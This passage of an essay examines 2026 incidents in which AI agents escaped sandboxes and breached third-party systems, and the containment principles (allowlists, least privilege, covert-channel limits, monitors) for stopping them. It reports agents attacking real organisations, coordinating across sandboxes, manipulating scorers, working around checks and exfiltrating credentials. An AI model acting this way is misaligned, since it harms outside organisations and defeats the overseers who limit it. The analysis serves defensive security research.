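A sceptic could blame many of the 2026 incidents mainly on the people who set up the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this objection a good deal of support. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

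In each case, Claude was asked to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the tests. The models used basic techniques and exploited no complex vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded at the time that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people want.

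(Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but this is not the chance that an agent will use an open connection. The total presumably includes many runs in which the agent found the hidden information without having to look elsewhere.)

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which fits the objection best because it is hard to call an agent relentless when it tried to quit and could not. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to stop, but the command for stopping did not work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times, but in the meantime it looked for other targets and broke into a third party's system.

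Because the same partner built the tests in all four incidents, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent failures by models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own tests. The instructions and software around a model also matter. In a report quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal set-up could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

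But a connection that people left open by mistake is clearly a route that designers did not list. The objection concerns how the route came to exist, while the first premise requires only that it did. A persistent agent is also likely to find an open connection eventually, especially over thousands of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that cybersecurity tests favour persistence and creativity.

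Security gaps also seem to be common. When Anthropic checked its internal tests, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. An OpenAI agent used an endpoint that a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs had left open to anyone on the internet, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*. These companies have unusually strong reasons to be careful, so a typical office probably has more security gaps.

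Anthropic has since moved away from its July conclusion. In September, after searching about 481 million transcripts, it reported that the models had also shown biased reasoning and recklessness. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise.

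Models also behave differently in similar conditions. Anthropic gave eight of its models simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, and the newer Mythos 5.1 in none. The precise figures depend on an automated tester that was trying to provoke bad behaviour, but such large differences suggest that the set-up does not explain everything. It is encouraging that one of the most capable models had the lowest rate.

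The objection is right that the four incidents required little skill. They are poor evidence that an agent can defeat a well-built barrier, and Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to reach outside resources in the internal tests that ran inside its own sandbox software. OpenAI's speedrun case is better evidence of that ability, since its sandbox was at least meant to be closed and the model had to find a weakness. But the low level of skill is not very reassuring, because a route that needs only basic techniques is also open to weaker and cheaper agents, which people can run in much larger numbers.

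### Many attempts or good inference

An agent can find an escape route by trying every option or by working out which one is likely to succeed. The incidents involved both methods, in different proportions.

Most of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark look like good inference. An agent that reads a checking program, notices what the program doesn't check and submits an empty file needs few attempts during the task, though it may have made many in training. In the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of the runs with an exploit included an explicit rationale for it, usually that the shortcut was more efficient.

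Anthropic's incidents involved far more trial and error. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the three cases Anthropic studied in depth each took roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions. Opus 4.7 spent about its first 1,800 actions failing to get what it needed from its intended target. It then widened its search, and within about 30 more actions it found and began attacking a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. Its persistence led it to look elsewhere, but it chose the new target through a mistaken inference.

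An internal research model came closest to brute-force search. When its target shut down automatically partway through the exercise, it scanned roughly 9,000 others for a replacement. But it used some reasoning to choose them, starting with addresses near the original target, which it mistakenly thought belonged to other contestants.

Mythos 5 settled on its plan within about 70 actions and then needed more than 1,300 to carry it out, including many failed attempts to open an account. Köhler's chimpanzees also combined insight with trial and error when they stacked boxes.

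*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both methods on a much larger scale in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to share ideas, and about 700 joined the attack.

The speedrun case is harder to classify because OpenAI does not say how many attempts the model made during its hour. The model may have failed hundreds of times, or it may have read for a long time and then had one good idea. OpenAI attributes the difference from earlier models to persistence, but a model that can disprove a famous conjecture probably also reasons better than they did.

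Companies publish detailed accounts of the runs that led to incidents and very little about the rest. If thousands of other runs were just as long and found no escape route, the number of attempts explains less than it appears to, and the successful agents may have had better ideas or an easier route to find. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which could make it possible to compare the runs that led to incidents with others.

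## Containment that does not depend on foreseeing the route

Designers have to set an agent's limits before they know whether it will search for a way out or infer one, so those limits should not depend on foreseeing the route. It is hard to block a route nobody has thought of, but computer security has had a partial answer since the 1970s, which is to work out what a program needs and refuse everything else.

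### Listing what is bad and listing what is needed

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the security engineer Marcus Ranum ridiculed "enumerating badness", the practice of listing known threats and blocking them. A typical antivirus program of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and by some estimates 200 to 700 new threats appeared every month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. A list allowing only those programs would have been much shorter, and it would also have stopped viruses that nobody had written yet.

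The office has the same choice. Its fifty endpoints allow 127,550 sequences of up to three requests. Banning the preview service would remove about 6% of them, while permitting only the file server would remove them all.

Ranum expected executives to object that their networks were too complicated to list everything they needed. He replied that people who don't know what their technology is doing can't plan for it either. This reply is less convincing for agents, because people buy a general-purpose agent largely when they can't list in advance what it will need. Command-line access is also only one entry on such a list, yet it permits nearly everything. Listing what is needed works best for narrow, stable jobs like fetching one file.

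Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. This also makes mistakes easier to notice. If the office forgets to grant access to the file server, the errand fails and somebody complains that morning, whereas nobody notices a forgotten ban on the preview service because the report still arrives as usual.

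Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended least privilege, which means giving every program only the permissions its job requires. The office agent violated this principle because it had access to fifty endpoints it didn't need. Least privilege limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact.

These principles still require some foresight, because someone has to work out what the job needs. But a single job has few needs, and the office will soon notice if it has forgotten one, whereas it might discover a forgotten route only after an agent has used it. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that proving a system prevents all unauthorised use would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

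### Lampson's confinement problem

A program can also misuse a permission it does need. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Computer scientists already knew fairly well how to stop such a program from reading anything else. The confinement problem is how to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner.

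Some leaks are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open. Others use things that nobody thinks of as messages. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode information in the amount. It can also vary the computer's load in a pattern that another program detects by measuring how fast the machine runs. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for this last kind of path, which nobody intended to carry any information.

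Forbidding the program to call any other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considered this "quite impractical", because even innocent requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed that the customer should determine what goes into each channel. If the customer fixes the bill in advance, the program can't encode anything in it. Where this would take too many resources, the customer can instead limit how much information a channel carries.

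Suppose the office agent has read the budget and can choose the name of a file that outsiders can see. A choice among 1,024 names carries 10 bits of information, which is enough to reveal roughly what the director earns but far too little for the whole report. If the office chooses the name instead, the agent can't use it to send information, however clever its code is.

The office can therefore close this channel without guessing how an agent would use it. But it first has to realise that file names are a channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Designers can apply the rule to each channel they know about, but they can't be sure they have covered the whole system.

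### Measures matched to the premises

An agent that searches needs routes, attempts and a signal, and designers can reduce all three. They cannot change the fact that search can succeed without understanding, but they can give the agent less reason to search and limit the damage if it finds a route. The table applies one measure of each kind to the office.

| Measure in the office | What it reduces | What it leaves open | What it costs |
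|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only the file server, and only to read one file | Routes | Flaws in the file server | No fallback if the server is down, and a new permission for each new errand |
| Allow only five more requests after a refusal | Attempts | A route the agent guesses early | Errands that a sixth request would have completed |
| Accept the report only if the file server's log shows the transfer | The signal | The agent has still read the budget | Rejection of legitimate copies, such as a backup |
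| Check that the errand is possible, and accept "I couldn't get it" as a result | The reason to search | An agent that keeps trying anyway | Staff time, and some errands abandoned too early |
| Give the agent a copy without the salaries | Damage | Everything else in the copy | An incomplete report |

Removing routes is the most dependable of these measures because it works however the agent behaves. When Thaman closed unneeded routes in a benchmark, agents still completed almost as many tasks as before.

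The office might be able to keep all fifty endpoints. The preview service was a problem because it read the budget with its own permission and never checked the agent's. If every service checked whether the requester was allowed to read the file, the agent could not get the budget through a preview, and previews would still work. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, reaches a similar conclusion about a gym-booking agent whose permissions limited which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends basing permission for every action on who is acting, what they are doing, which resource it affects and under what conditions. Permissions should also become narrower when one agent delegates work to another.

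Credentials need the same treatment, since an agent that has a stored password can access everything the password opens. Anthropic's Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the isolated environment and supplies a temporary token with narrower permissions, which can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

A limit on attempts works best against blind search. An agent that picks endpoints at random, without repeating any, has a 10% chance of reaching the preview service in five requests, while one that picks the preview service 20% of the time has a 67% chance. A limit is also much weaker if it resets with every run. Even if each run searches blindly and remembers nothing, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first 22 runs will find the service. The office would do better to count refusals across all its runs.

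Another safeguard is to stop a run at the first refusal. Anthropic has adopted a version in which a classifier blocks an action it flags as a suspected violation, ends the task and alerts a person. But if the file server fails for harmless reasons once in 20 requests, a strict rule would end 5% of errands needlessly. The server could avoid this by answering "busy" for harmless failures and "forbidden" for refusals. That helps an honest agent, but it also gives a searching agent some partial feedback.

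Better scoring mainly helps in training, where it can stop an agent from forming a habit. It can't undo a breach, because the office agent would already have read the budget by the time the log check rejected its report.

An agent has less reason to search for an escape route if its task is possible and reporting failure is acceptable. It also needs a working way to give up, unlike in one of Anthropic's incidents, where the stop command was broken.

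Limits on damage are meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed. They work well against deletion, because the office can restore a backup that the agent can't reach. They offer little protection against disclosure, which nobody can undo, so the office has to decide what the copy contains before the agent sees it. Sometimes the only adequate limit is to withhold the agent altogether. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it could do too much damage.

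### Containment in Anthropic's products

Anthropic's May 2026 account describes how several of these measures worked in practice. Claude Code, its agent for programmers, originally asked the user for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests.

That figure alone is not evidence of carelessness, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of requests if 999 out of 1,000 were harmless. More worryingly, users paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew, and this problem appeared within weeks. Experienced users approved requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which becomes harder as agents write longer commands and work in teams.

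Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox in which Claude Code could read files and write in its own workspace but had no network access by default. This reduced permission requests by 84%. Anthropic later added auto mode, in which another model judges commands before they run. Auto mode blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands but misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent made five such attempts and the misses were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one got through. Anthropic therefore treats auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

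How Anthropic isolates an agent depends on what the product has to do and how well its users can judge the agent's actions:

- The chat service claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment that disappears after the session. The agent can do little damage to a user's computer, but it has no access to the user's files and no lasting workspace.
- Claude Code works on the user's own machine. Most of its users are programmers, who can usually understand a command before approving it.
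- Cowork is for office workers, who often can't. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can see only the folders the user has chosen. A folder can be read-only, or the agent can be allowed to change files but not delete them.

Stronger isolation made the Cowork agent less reliable and harder to monitor. At first, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, so that only the code the agent executes still runs there. The virtual machine also hid the agent from customers' own security software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

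One exercise shows why Anthropic puts limiting the environment ahead of trying to influence the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending stored credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. Checking whether the agent was following the user's wishes would not have helped, because the instructions came from the user. Blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of reach would have worked regardless of what anyone intended.

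Anthropic reports that standard isolation software held up in every deployment, while parts the company built itself failed. These included the filter that let Cowork's files out through a permitted address, which now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Because of another flaw, Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a malicious project could run commands before the user answered.

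Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protection mechanisms small and simple helps explain this pattern. A flaw that opens an unwanted path causes no trouble in normal use, so people find it only by looking for it, and they have searched standard software for such flaws for years. But Anthropic's record covers only its own products up to May 2026, and a clean record against the agents of that time is limited evidence about later agents.

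### Siren and its weakened sandboxes

In November 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which tested what Claude models do when a sandbox has a hole in it. The researchers gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something useful just outside, such as a password or a file. Such holes also occur in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes four incidents to a misconfiguration.

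Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test put six models through the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios, using 26 kinds of sandbox. No scenario gave the model permission to leave, but many added pressure such as a deadline. According to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), a second, secure sandbox surrounded the weak one to prevent real accidents.

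The four newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. The researchers separately counted misaligned use, their term for any use of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The newest models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. O’Rahilly told Wired that extra training on following rules could be a major reason for the drop.

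This is a large improvement, but how much it helps depends on what is outside. An agent that finds a password and leaves it alone may do no harm, but one that opens the budget report has read it, even if it then decides not to use it.

The simplest remedy was a short text in the model's instructions that described the sandbox and gave six rules, including one to stop and report when the task needed something the model had not been given. This made models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox, depending on the model. A tool for reporting holes in the sandbox reduced the rate of reaching outside by 7 to 33 percentage points. With the text, the tool and auto mode together, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six models never misused what they found.

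In five of the six models, the rate also fell by 23 to 26 points when the researchers removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by no more than 6 points. Telling an agent to search thoroughly in effect asks it to make more attempts, so people may be unknowingly encouraging agents to look for escape routes.

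These percentages don't estimate how often agents escape in ordinary use, because the scenarios were designed to be tempting and the models ran without the safeguards included in Anthropic's products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, also relays Anthropic's warning that the remedies do not replace configuring a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws. Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any barrier, but Siren can't support that comparison because every barrier in it had a way through.

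The models may also have realised that they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in a separate set of audits, an automated judge found that such awareness had influenced a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic's report on the model gave little indication of how this awareness changed its behaviour. O'Rahilly told Wired that in other experiments Claude behaved more responsibly when it believed a situation was real. If the same is true of Siren, it would overstate the problem, but the size of the effect is unknown.

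Rules also work only when the agent follows them. If a model still reached outside its environment in 2% of scenarios despite the rules, 10,000 equally tempting tasks would produce about 200 violations. That may be acceptable if the exposed information is trivial, such as a canteen menu, but an office with real secrets would still want the security hole fixed.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's response to its persistent research model put more emphasis on monitoring. The model had published results against instructions and, in another task, knowingly worked around an automated check. OpenAI suspended internal access, built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs, and made those runs easier for users to inspect.

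The main addition was a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. It can pause the session and ask the user whether the work should continue. This is useful for chains of actions that each look harmless, because the monitor doesn't need a list of bad chains. But it must recognise what a chain is leading to, which might be difficult if the route is unusual enough.

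OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the first several weeks. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the replays covered failures that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so it pairs testing with limited release and the ability to pause.

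### Whether containment is enough

By September 2026, there was reason to doubt that standard isolation software would hold. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a tester who asked a specialised cybersecurity model to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that such a machine cannot contain a capable agent. The tester blamed the amount of software an agent can attack, since even a simulated display adds code that may contain flaws. This supports applying least privilege to sandboxes as well as agents, because a virtual machine with fewer features has less code to attack.

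In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He recounts that the agents could reach the network only through a single service. They began probing for a way out around April and had found one by late May, through previously unknown flaws in that service. A strict allowlist was not enough because the one service it permitted was itself vulnerable.

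Green also describes failures that had little to do with the quality of the sandbox. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages to other agents and did nothing. The company acted in early July, when heavy traffic crashed the service, but rebuilt the system without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. By July 19, agents had administrator access to a research cluster. Better-run containment would probably have ended the episode much sooner, even if it could not have prevented the first escape.

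Isolating each agent may also fail to isolate the group. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that agents in separate sandboxes changed one another's behaviour by leaving instructions in a shared store of software. He warns that personal agents connected by email and shared documents would have everything needed for a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. Saltzer and Schroeder had advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one is a possible path between those users.

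In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will try just as hard if their motives stay the same. The agents she studied kept coordinating after they had found the answers they wanted, and tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them. She wants developers, researchers and governments to find out how to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and to agree on rules that apply to every developer.

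Siren gives Cotra some support, since the newest models misused outside material much less often than older ones. But motives are harder to inspect than permissions, so a developer who tries to change them through training still needs protection in case the training fails. Cotra objects to relying on secure environments alone, which is compatible with using them. Her objection applies more strongly to a filter, in which an agent six months from now may find a flaw, than to keeping a file where the agent cannot reach it.

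Some isolation properties hold however capable the agent becomes. The forum post *Side-channels* considers a deterministic computation, one whose output depends only on its input. If such a program has no clock, network access or source of randomness, it can't learn anything about the outside world beyond what its inputs imply. For example, a system that learned Go only by playing against itself could become extraordinarily strong at the game without learning any biology. The guarantee applies only to information going in. According to the post, information can still leak out, which is the problem Lampson described, and the output can influence people who read it.

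Commenters questioned whether real hardware could meet these conditions. Rounding errors can reveal something about the processor, and a hardware fault might serve as a crude clock. The post's author replied that memory errors are too rare and random to teach a program anything useful. One study found 0.2 to 20 errors per billion device hours. Training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 1 to 3 million device hours, so the expected total is between 0.0002 and 0.06 errors. The author conceded that no engineering is perfect, but considered the remaining risk negligible for a carefully built system. The commenters' doubts seem reasonable for deliberate exploitation of a hardware flaw, which is harder to rule out than random errors.

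Even if the guarantee is sound, it excludes most useful agents, because a language model has already learned a great deal about the world from training and an agent that fetches files has to receive live replies. In *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the UK AI Security Institute describes an agent it placed in a sandbox with measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An agent with restricted access can still draw inferences from the information it has to see.

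### Measures that withstand insight

Insight makes some of these measures much less useful. An agent that understands why the preview service can read the budget needs only one request, so a limit of five doesn't stop it. Uninformative error messages don't help much, because the agent isn't relying on them. It may also predict what a scoring program will check. Measures that depend on the agent's ignorance are particularly fragile, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection to work even when attackers know the design.

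The strength of a barrier is hard to measure. Anyone can calculate how long it takes to try every four-letter password, but an attacker can get past some barriers only by finding a mistake in how they were built. Nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. An agent with insight might find the mistake in an afternoon, so it is not very reassuring that weaker agents have failed for years.

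Clear rules and an acceptable way to report failure can still work, because they affect whether an agent chooses to use a route it has found. An agent with insight may even understand a rule's purpose better and apply it to cases the rule's writers missed, but that understanding gives no protection if the agent isn't disposed to follow the rule.

The most reliable measures leave the agent no workaround to find. It can't use a credential it never receives, send a message over a connection that doesn't exist, or choose a file name that the office has already fixed. It also can't destroy a backup on an unplugged disk in a locked cupboard. If the budget report is kept on paper in the same cupboard, no sequence of API requests can retrieve it, so someone from the office has to fetch it.
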